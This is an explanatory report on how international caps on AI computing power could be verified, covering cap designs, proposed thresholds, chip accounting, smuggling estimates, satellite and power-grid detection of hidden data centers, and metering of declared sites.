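# Verifying Compute Caps: Power Monitoring, Chip Telemetry, Inspections, Whistleblowers and Penalties

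## What a compute cap limits and what a verifier must establish

A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the AI chips that a state or company may hold, or on the computation it may use for a stated purpose. "Compute" means computing power. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, calls it an umbrella term whose meaning depends on context. In discussions of caps, it covers both the chips and the calculations they perform. People who propose caps want to slow the development of the most capable AI systems, or to halt it short of superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task) until researchers know how to make such systems safe.

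A party that slows down while its rivals carry on loses ground, so each party will want evidence about the others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) observes that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can determine one another's compliance. The verifier is the party that checks compliance, and may be a rival state, an international agency or an auditor. The operator is the company or state body that runs the chips. It declares what chips it holds, where they are and what they run. The verifier's job is to find out whether there has been any diversion, which means moving chips or computing time from declared, permitted use to undeclared or prohibited use.

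### Why chips are the thing to limit

An AI model is a program whose behavior depends on billions of numerical settings. Training is the computation that adjusts those settings by running large amounts of data through the model. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer users' requests. Both happen mostly on AI chips, which perform huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Operators install them by the thousand in data centers, buildings with the power and cooling the chips need.

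Chips are expensive, specialized physical objects, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them. Progress in AI also depends on algorithms, data and skilled people, but an algorithm can be carried on a memory stick or in a researcher's head. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that computing resources are measurable and that few companies have them in quantity. Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the choke points: only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips.

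A regulator can also measure computation during training, before there is a finished model to test. But computation is only a proxy for danger. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that an ideal agreement might approve each system based on a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe. They fall back on training compute because the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough to say what a safety case should contain.

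The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP counts an amount of computation and FLOP/s its speed. An H100, the Nvidia chip that serves as the field's yardstick, has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s in a number format common in training. Operators own many types of chip, so analysts convert mixed fleets into H100-equivalents: the number of H100s with the same capacity. The computation in a training run is then

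C = n × s × u × t

where n is the number of H100-equivalents, s the peak speed of one, u the fraction of that speed the run achieves and t the time in seconds. With u at one half, a run of 10^24 FLOP occupies about 230 H100s for a hundred days, or about 63 of them for a year. A patient violator needs fewer chips.

Casper and colleagues (2025) point out that compute thresholds work as regulation only with clear accounting standards, and several technical ambiguities about what to count are unresolved. For instance, negotiators would have to settle whether discarded trial runs count toward the compute total.

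### Caps on stock, on runs and on shares

A stock cap limits how many chips a party holds, or how much capacity it may add. The blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a crude version in which the United States and China would agree on how many gigawatts of additional data centers each may build. A limit in FLOP/s works in much the same way, since speed rises with the number of chips working together. The verifier of a stock cap has to count hardware but can mostly ignore what the hardware is doing.

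A run cap limits the total computation in a single training run, but not the number of chips an operator may own. The verifier therefore has to know what the chips did and for how long, and whether two jobs that look separate are parts of the same run.

A share cap limits the fraction of an operator's computing time that goes to a given purpose. The most specific example is *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which proposes that AI companies use no more than 15% of their compute for capabilities research and development, meaning any work that makes AI more capable. In its example of a company without a cap, that work takes 64% of compute and serving customers takes 19%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would add a year before AI systems that improve AI set off runaway progress. They think a year is most likely not enough, and would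 use it to put a more durable regime in place.

The difficulty with a share cap is defining capabilities work. Larsen and Dean concede that they have no crisp line between it and other work, and they count a project as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes minimum shares for permitted uses, for example 70% for serving outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for everything else. To avoid arguments over what counts as safety research, it would require companies to publish nearly all the code and outputs from that 25%, which would also make it a poor place to hide commercially valuable work.

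### The limits on the table

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements or their verification and found that four set a numerical limit. The strictest is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors a halt. The other three, also from 2025, are in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The last column below applies the formula above, assuming chips run at half their peak speed.

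| Proposal | Run prohibited above | Run licensed or monitored above | Limits on speed or cluster size | H100s needed to reach the prohibited size in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training (further training of an existing model) | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s | about 230 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given | about 2,300 |
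| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Prohibited above 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s), licensed above 10^17 | about 230,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Prohibited above 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s), licensed above 10^18 | about 230,000 |

The prohibited sizes differ by a factor of a thousand, and much of that gap comes from differences in caution. Scher and colleagues set their limit low because, they say, nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. Their limit would forbid repeating the training of models that were already public in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that they estimate took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would allow a run 250 times larger.

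A limit on cluster size matters most when combined with a run cap, because the two together determine how long a violation takes. Scher and colleagues would prohibit groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. A hidden cluster of exactly 16 would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Under Miotti and colleagues' limits, a cluster at the maximum speed would take more than six years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Under Aguirre's limits, it would take less than eight months, giving a verifier far less time to notice.

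### Three routes to a breach

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the ways of breaking a cap by where the chips come from. An operator can leave existing chips out of its declaration, acquire new chips that never enter the register of production and sales, or use declared chips for a prohibited purpose in a facility open to monitoring. A verifier therefore has to establish that the original declaration was complete, that every chip made since then is registered, and that the declared chips ran what the operator says they ran.

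Undeclared chips break a stock cap directly. They also undermine the other two kinds of cap, though the effect on a share cap is less obvious. If an operator declares a million H100-equivalents, spends exactly 15% of their time on capabilities research, and uses another 100,000 hidden ones only for that research, the true share is almost 23%, even though every figure in its disclosure is accurate. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, makes the broader point that a company can evade almost any restriction on the inputs to AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored compute. This holds even for rules that never mention compute, such as a mandatory delay before a company uses a new model internally.

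New chips that bypass the register mainly threaten a stock cap, because they gradually make the initial count out of date. They can also be used for prohibited runs. If every new chip is registered, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of the agreement, since the hidden stock cannot grow afterward. Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly confident that new production can be controlled, because so few plants can make the chips that governments could, in the worst case, halt production. They also judge that a secret plant could not make frontier AI chips today.

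Prohibited use of declared chips violates run caps and share caps but not a stock cap. The verifier knows where the chips are but needs to learn about their workload (the job they are running), which is also what an operator most wants to keep secret. If monitoring leaves doubt, someone can still cut the power to the building. That isn't possible for chips that nobody has found, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that verification is most likely to fail at detecting hidden capacity.

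Their confidence about the other two routes is conditional. They leave out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, and they do not examine how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. The second omission matters a lot for any agreement between rivals.

### Why a fixed threshold loses force

Researchers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same computation. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a run at their own threshold of 10^24 FLOP will produce a better model in a few years than it would today, potentially a much better one. If the parties leave the threshold unchanged, permitted runs will become steadily more dangerous. If they lower it to keep pace, they will have to catch smaller violations among more possible violators.

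Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10^27 FLOP when the agreement starts. To reach it in a hundred days, a violator needs about 230,000 H100s, which are hard to hide. After two tenfold improvements in algorithms, the violator needs only 2,300. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable only down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so satellites could no longer be relied on to find the violation. A measure's detection probability, the chance that it raises an alarm, is meaningful only for a violation of stated size and duration, and better algorithms reduce the size needed for a given capability.

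Better hardware has the same effect, because it fits a given amount of computation into a smaller building. So do training methods that need less communication between chips, because they let an operator spread a run over several small sites or over consumer hardware. The use of consumer hardware worries the planners of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario for a negotiated slowdown. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a defense of the plan, they think that if production of consumer chips were on course to roughly double, governments might have to put them under a tradable quota or have manufacturers redesign them so that they cannot train AI.

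Share caps contain no FLOP figure to go out of date, but they also weaken over time. If a fleet doubles, a 15% share allows twice as much research compute, and each hour of it achieves more as algorithms improve. To address the weakening of caps in general, Scher and colleagues propose restricting some AI research as well as computation. Nobody seems to have measured how much this would slow the weakening, and Koopmanschap and Barten list the question as future work.

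### Who is asking for a cap

No compute cap between states is in force in December 2026, and neither of the AI commitments the United States and China made this autumn limits computing power. At their September summit, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

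On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that is the best-known appeal for the means to set a limit. In the text, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they write that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and ask the US government to support an international effort to build them. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. The letter does not call for a cap or a pause now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that many signatories do not want a pause. By one count that Mowshowitz quotes, the signatories were about 4%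 of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though a much larger share of the senior staff.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace of development by mid-September. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, summarize four possible international agreements that Amodei ranked from most to least feasible: a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, shared testing of models before release, a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, and a substantial limit on the overall rate of development. A compute cap would be a tool for the last two. Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles while leaving each side its deterrent. The Trump administration has resisted a slowdown, and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute called the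 necessary coordination "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, gives the most detailed account of what such a deal might look like. Its announcement presents the plan, which delays superintelligence until 2040, as a recommendation. One critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan describes at length how governments would make all use of compute visible to each other but gives no procedure for deciding what to do with the information. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, makes a similar complaint about the wider debate, that pacing is a popular idea but no one knows yet how it would work in practice.

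## Finding chips outside the declaration: chip counts, satellite images and grid records

A verifier can start looking for hidden chips in the paperwork, before anyone looks at a building. Some company made every AI chip, sold it and shipped it, and each step leaves a record. For a single country, the sum is

unexplained chips = chips made or imported − chips declared − chips exported − chips scrapped

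Nuclear inspectors keep the same kind of account for uranium and plutonium, and call it a material balance. In a chip account, the remainder may include hidden chips, but some of it comes from mistakes and delays in the records. The verifier has to judge whether the remainder is bigger than those could explain, and whether it is big enough to break the cap.

### Following each chip from the factory

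Officials could keep an almost exact count of chips made after the agreement starts. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a register that tracks every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility. Governments would refuse transfers outside the system by default and halt any plant whose output they could not track. Chips that report their own location could allow officials to keep tracking them after installation.

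Officials would need to check the register against records that other people keep for other reasons. Customs offices on both sides of a border count the same shipment, so their counts would differ if chips went missing on the way. A buyer's payments should match the number of chips it registers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) also suggests using the documents of data center suppliers, because a data center needs many specialized components besides chips. An operator that has bought cooling and power equipment for 50,000 chips but declares 10,000 would need to explain the difference.

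Investigators of chip smuggling already make such comparisons. The research group Epoch AI collects several of them in *Diversion and resale* (2026), its estimate of how many chips have reached China in breach of US export controls. In the largest case, US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company. The prosecutors argue, in part, that the front company had far too little room to store or use what it ordered.

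The report also gives a real example of a chip balance. According to Bloomberg, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 come to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, because most of them seem to be newer, faster models. Under the previous section's assumptions, they could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about seven months. But the gap does not prove that Megaspeed diverted chips, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that it diverted none.

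### How many chips nobody can place

Counts of existing chips are much rougher, since nobody kept a register when they were sold. The best public substitute is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which estimates who holds the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report from these data that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owning company. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these chips too, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for.

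A hidden cluster cannot contain more chips than that remainder, but the maximum is high. A million H100s running at half their peak speed would perform more than 4 × 10^27 FLOP in a hundred days. That is four times the highest limit that any proposal in the previous section sets for a single run, and over 4,000 times the strictest, 10^24 FLOP.

The ceiling is also reliable only if the companies that own the other chips declare all of them. Epoch AI has matched only about 15% of the world's chips (about three million) to particular facilities. Its map of data centers covers only large sites, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that not all construction records are public, because state and local laws vary. So a company could still leave a building out of its declaration even if the verifier knows how many chips it owns. But the verifier would at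 least know how many chips to ask about, which is the main use of ownership data when an agreement begins.

"Traced" also overstates what Epoch AI did, since it did not follow individual chips. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts start with chip vendors' revenue and divide it among buyers using company statements and outside estimates. Nvidia discloses only that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. Outside estimates from 2024 attributed about 11% of that revenue to Meta. If that share had stayed the same, the portion of Meta's capital spending going to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025, during an AI building boom, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%.

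This is a sensible use of financial records, but an error of one percentage point on 20.2 million chips is about 200,000 chips. Timing adds to the error, because Nvidia books a sale when the hardware reaches its immediate customer, often a server assembler, and the chips may not run in a data center until weeks or months later. A government that could demand Nvidia's sales ledger should be able to make a far more accurate estimate.

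### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips are counted in the world total, but under the wrong owner. Epoch AI leaves them out of its figure for China, so its tables presumably list most of them among the unnamed "Other" customers or under the company that first bought them.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity and roughly a third of China's. Epoch AI used two methods. The first started from exports. Its analysts added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and for smuggling that never came to light, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, they multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a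 year, which gave a median of 700,000.

The two medians are close, but both calculations rest on guesses. The export figure depends mostly on the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Earlier estimates do not resolve this uncertainty. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) put the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from CNAS, so the three estimates are only partly independent.

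These numbers may overstate how many chips would stay hidden under an agreement. The smugglers hid the chips from the United States, and selling them is not illegal within China, so Beijing could find and declare many of them if it wanted to. The numbers do show how controls on transfers perform when buyers are willing to pay double. One order of 2,400 chips was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia staff, yet Epoch AI counts it among those that reached Chinese buyers. Unless a register worked much better than today's export controls, the hidden stock would keep growing after the agreement began.

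### What satellite images show

When records leave some chips unaccounted for, analysts have to look for the buildings that might hold them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the data center features that analysts can recognize in images where each pixel covers half a meter of ground. The main hall is usually the largest building in the area, with a flat and often pale roof. There may be a substation nearby, which looks like an open concrete lot with transformers and steel frames, though operators in hot countries sometimes put the substation indoors. Backup generators appear as regular rows of narrow boxes along the hall, and cooling towers as clusters of large round fans. A building of the same size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

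Large data centers take a long time to build, so images taken months apart show the site growing. Inspectors can also use the images to check what operators say. In case studies of a site in the United Arab Emirates and of xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists found that company announcements did not match the activity visible on the ground. However, the federation concentrated on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW and noted that smaller ones may sit in ordinary city buildings without any of these features.

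Satellite images don't show the chips themselves, so analysts estimate a site's capacity from the equipment outside, usually with help from other records. For example, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry puts a Nebraska site at 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW, based on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, regulatory filings and the chips on the market at the time. Satellite images reveal few of an operator's secrets. Another state can also take them without permission, so satellite imaging is the only method in this section that works against an uncooperative government.

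Infrared images can add the heat that a site gives off. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so a large data center needs cooling equipment out of proportion to its floor area, and Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the key distinguishing feature. They follow it down in size:

- A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 MW and fits into roughly 2,000 square meters. It needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of US commercial buildings with less than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building is odd.
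- At 1,000 H100-equivalents, vendors' standard designs use air-cooled chillers, long boxes on the roof or beside the building. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too.
- At 100 H100-equivalents, everything fits in a 12-meter container with the sort of air-conditioning units found on 43% of US commercial buildings.

The main test of this reasoning is a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognize data centers. It identified every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. The result shows that detection gets worse below 10 MW, but four sites are too few to show how much worse, because a classifier with a one-half chance of detecting each site would still miss all four about one time in sixteen. Since the largest missed site was 3.2 MW, the result also doesn't show exactly where detection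 starts to get worse.

Koopmanschap and Barten give no false-alarm rate for the classifier, but a search of a whole country depends on that rate as much as on the detection probability. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, so wrongly flagging 1% of them would send inspectors to about 59,000 buildings.

Aircraft and drones can photograph a building from the side and in finer detail, which resolves some doubtful cases. The photographs still show only the outside, and a state can close its airspace to these flights. Seismic and acoustic sensors can detect vibration from cooling machinery, even underground, but someone has to place them near an already suspected site.

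### Flat loads on the grid

Utilities already measure power use, which can help reveal AI chips hidden under a roof. Chips in a training run work day and night, so their site draws nearly constant power, while most businesses use much more by day than by night. Steadiness is usually measured by the load factor, which is the average load divided by the peak. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5, and a site that never switches off comes close to 1.

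*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) is the most detailed study of this signal. It starts with the smallest group of chips that any proposal would control, the 16 H100s in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Each chip needs about 1 kW, including its share of the server, and cooling adds around 60%, so the group draws about 26 kW. That is as much power as 20 American homes use, and enough for Parshall to rule out ordinary residential meters.

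A 26 kW load is not unusual for a business. A verifier has to tell the target apart from innocent sites that look the same, and the number of those sites grows quickly as the target shrinks. Koopmanschap and Barten take their counts from a 2023 survey by Pilz and Heim, who estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, with 70% confidence, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The 0.1 MW threshold corresponds to only 100 H100-equivalents. Both counts cover only known data centers, and the first is probably too low because it misses some corporate and Chinese sites. A 10 MW load could also belong to a chip factory, a paper mill, a large hospital or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified.

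At 10 MW, inspectors could visit every candidate. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit all aluminum smelters, which are bigger sites, to make sure that none has become a secret data center. At 0.1 MW, the sources disagree. Koopmanschap and Barten say that a steady load of this size would disappear among mid-size customers with refrigeration or round-the-clock operations, of which the United States has millions. Parshall's figures suggest that there are far fewer such customers. Only about 943,000 US commercial buildings average more than 25 kW. In a measured sample of 796 buildings that average over 50 kW, 6 had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month, and a national computer model of the building stock contained almost none with a load that flat. Applying the measured share to the model's roughly 492,000 buildings of that size would give about 3,700 flat loads nationwide.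 The sample was not random and left out factories, but inspectors could probably manage a list of about that length.

### When hidden chips share a meter

The flat profile disappears if the chips sit behind the meter of a much larger business. Parshall assumes that the host would have to use at least five times as much electricity as the chips, because a smaller host's bill would look suspicious. About 235,000 US sites are large enough to mask a group of 16 H100s. Verifiers could not tell from meter readings which of these sites to suspect, so inspectors would have to visit a random selection.

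This is less hopeless than it sounds, because 16 chips cannot do much. A violator who wants to train a large model in small groups needs many of them, and the verifier has to find only one. If there are N possible hosts and S of them hold chips, the number of visits that gives a probability g of finding at least one is

k = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] / d

where d is the chance that a visit to the right site succeeds. A run of 10^26 FLOP within two years takes about 131 groups of 16 chips. With N at 235,000, g at 95% and d at 1, the formula gives about 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

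| Size of the covert run | Groups of 16 chips needed | Inspections a year | Groups of 2,048 chips needed | Inspections a year | Inspections a year if the group size is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | about 24,100 | 1 | about 330 | about 40,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | about 2,650 | 1 | about 330 | about 6,700 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | about 270 | 12 | about 80 | about 800 |

Large groups of chips are easy to find because few businesses use enough electricity to mask them. A group of 2,048 H100s draws 3.3 MW, and Parshall estimates that fewer than a thousand US sites could absorb that load. Violators who use smaller groups have many more possible hosts, but they also need more of them, and each additional host involves more people who might reveal the violation.

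Random inspection is less practical under a strict cap. At the 10^24 FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose, two groups of 16 chips would be enough for a two-year run. The same formula gives about 90,000 inspections a year, three times the workplace agency's total. If half the visits to the right site fail, inspectors would have to visit sites more than once. Random inspection behind the meter therefore works well against the large runs that looser caps prohibit, but poorly against a violator who needs only a few dozen chips.

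The estimate is uncertain because nobody has measured how often a visit would succeed, and the rule that a host must be five times larger is an assumption. Parshall also looked for the switching and pulsing of AI jobs farther up the grid, on the feeder lines that leave neighborhood substations, and the signal was detectable on some of them. But at one false alarm per line per day, the roughly 200,000 feeder lines in the United States would produce six million false alarms a month, so for now the customer's own meter is a much better source.

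Most importantly, the method requires honest meter readings. Parshall considers a government that searches its own grid and trusts the measurements. Under an agreement between rivals, the records would come from utilities that the suspected government regulates or owns, so that government could withhold or alter them. Detailed consumption records also reveal much about ordinary businesses unrelated to AI.

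### Power made on site

A site that generates its own electricity does not appear in the utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten consider on-site generation a relatively straightforward way to defeat power monitoring at any scale. They add that policies encouraging data centers to bring their own generation could make such sites look normal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce power on that scale, so a state could run a very large cluster without a grid connection.

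A large site that generates its own electricity needs equipment that is visible from above. According to the Federation of American Scientists, gas turbines are larger than backup generators and have exhaust stacks that appear as circles from above. Their heat and fuel deliveries also leave traces. Existing industrial plants with their own generators are harder to check. Parshall counted about fifty US industrial sites large enough to mask 20,000 H100s, and about half of them generate their own power. But a plant that diverted 32 MW to chips would have to sell less power or make less of its product, and regulators collect figures on both. Parshall does not analyze fully off-grid sites. Since on-site generation leaves no grid record, the verifier has to rely on satellite images, which are not much help at 1 MW or less.

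### What illegal cryptocurrency mines suggest

Cryptocurrency mining is the nearest precedent for hidden AI computing. The machines run constantly, give off a lot of heat and fit into ordinary buildings, and several governments have spent years looking for them.

Malaysia has the longest published count. The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025) reports that the national utility found 13,827 premises stealing electricity for mining between 2020 and August 2025, at a cost of 4.57 billion ringgit, or about $1.1 billion. The utility watches for jumps in demand, checks meters for tampering and has tested meters on neighborhood transformers. DW describes joint raids by police, energy regulators and anti-corruption officers. Smart meters, which report consumption automatically, detected 379 cases of electricity theft of all kinds in 2021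 and 1,900 in 2025. Illegal mining continues, however, and Bernama's *Bitcoin Mining Power Theft Costs Nation RM700 Mln A Year* (2026) reports that a deputy minister put the annual loss at 700 million ringgit in May 2026, slightly below the average of about 800 million in the earlier count.

Parshall collects cases from other countries in an appendix that Parshall says an AI model wrote. In Iran, the head of the state grid company said that the authorities had seized 240,000 mining machines in three years, which had used about 800 MW. One of his deputies estimated that 700,000 were still running and using 2,000 MW. On those figures, the authorities had seized about a quarter of the machines. Neither official explained how the authorities found the ones they seized.

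China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021 and ordered officials to analyze abnormal electricity use. In Sichuan, the state grid company flagged 26 mining projects for closure within days. Investigators in Jiangsu instead used network traffic to find 4,502 internet addresses involved in mining. Miners have to contact a shared network to get paid, but AI training does not require this. Mining also continued despite the ban. Data from Cambridge University showed almost no Bitcoin mining in China in August 2021 but 22% of the world total in September, which the researchers took as a sign of substantial underground activity.

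These cases show that utilities can find loads much smaller than 100 kW when they look. Sacramento's utility flagged homes that averaged as little as 3.8 kW, about a seventh of what 16 H100s would draw. The cases are weaker evidence of how likely detection is, because they don't include the sites that nobody found. The closest thing to a detection rate is for cannabis growers in British Columbia who stole electricity for their lamps. Parshall estimates that the utility there caught perhaps a tenth of the thieves each year before it installed smart meters. Afterward, the utility reported that theft had fallen by more than 80%.

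The comparison makes AI verification look easier than it is. Almost all the miners and growers were stealing power or paying a household rate for a commercial load, so the utility was losing money and had its own reason to search. One of its best tools was to subtract the electricity billed to customers from the electricity it sent down a line, which reveals only unbilled power. An AI site that pays its commercial bill adds equally to both figures, so this method would miss it. A government running a secret AI project could also tell the utility not to look.

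In another way, the comparison is too harsh. The Malaysian authorities have to find thousands of small, unrelated miners, and each one they miss costs money. A verifier searching for a large run spread over a hundred sites needs to find only one. If each site independently had a 10% chance of being found each year, at least one of the hundred would almost certainly be found in the first year. A single site with the same odds would have about an 81% chance of going undetected for two years.

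### How small a site each method can find

Koopmanschap and Barten combine evidence from satellites, aircraft, power records and human sources into an estimate for four sizes of site. They distinguish sites that nobody has tried to hide from sites that operators actively conceal.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | No deliberate concealment | Active concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but a verifier cannot rule it out with full confidence |
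| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite | A verifier cannot rule it out |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Much harder: cooling and power use resemble those of ordinary large buildings | Harder still |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive outward sign in images or in the size of the load | Harder still |

As sites get smaller, evidence from people declines more slowly than physical evidence, because even a small site needs people to build and maintain it. It still declines, because a smaller site employs fewer people and attracts less attention.

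Koopmanschap and Barten say that the boundary of 10,000 H100-equivalents for open sites rests mainly on Clymer's classifier. They regard it as evidence that detection is possible at that size, and think that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort or secret intelligence methods. Parshall's work, an example of more effort, suggests that a verifier with trusted meter data could pick out an unmasked site of 16 chips, more than 600 times smaller. The two results are compatible because Koopmanschap and Barten ask mainly whether the size of a load reveals a site, while Parshall also uses the load's shape over time and assumes full access to the records. A verifier inside a cooperative country could therefore search for sites well below 10,000 H100-equivalents, but one that has to rely on satellites probably could not.

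The column for active concealment is much more speculative. No tests support it, and Koopmanschap and Barten describe the range of possible outcomes as very uncertain. Hiding a site of any size also burdens the violator with extra construction, slower work or more people who know the secret, but nobody has quantified these burdens for AI sites.

All these limits are tied to power, and the power needed per unit of computing is falling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an improvement in chip efficiency of about 1.6 times a year. After five years at that rate, a site with the capacity of 10,000 H100s would need about 1 MW instead of 10 MW, which would put it in the range where Clymer's classifier missed everything.

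## Metering electricity at declared data centers

At a declared data center, the verifier knows where the chips are and can fit its own electricity meter to the supply cable. Because the meter is off-chip, the operator cannot alter its readings through software, as it might alter the power figures the chips report. The verifier can use the total energy to set an upper bound on how much computation the site could have done, and second-to-second changes in power draw can reveal what kind of work the chips are doing.

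### Power as a ceiling on computation

Every operation costs energy, so a site cannot compute more than its electricity supply allows. Take a site that draws 10 MW, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents. If each chip achieves 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, the site performs

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day.

At that rate, the whole site would take about three days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and almost eight years to reach 10^27. The ceiling therefore rules out a breach of the loosest proposed run caps at a site of this size, but it rules out almost no breaches of the strictest.

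An operator who diverted 5% of the chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 58 days. The metered total might not change, because those chips would otherwise have been doing permitted work.

These times depend on the chip model. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe how Meta planned a 150 MW data center. It had room for 108,000 H100s or 86,000 of the newer GB200s, and they projected that each GB200 would train models 2.4 times as fast as an H100. The table scales both options down to 10 MW.

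| Chips in a 10 MW site | H100-equivalents | FLOP a day | Days to 10^24 FLOP, whole site | Days to 10^24 FLOP, 5% of site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round figure of 1 kW per H100 | 10,000 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.9 | 58 |
| H100s, on Meta's figures | 7,200 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 4.0 | 80 |
| GB200s, on Meta's figures | 13,800 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 2.1 | 42 |

A verifier who mistook a site's GB200s for H100s would underestimate its computing capacity by almost half. The power reading is only useful with a reliable record of the installed chips.

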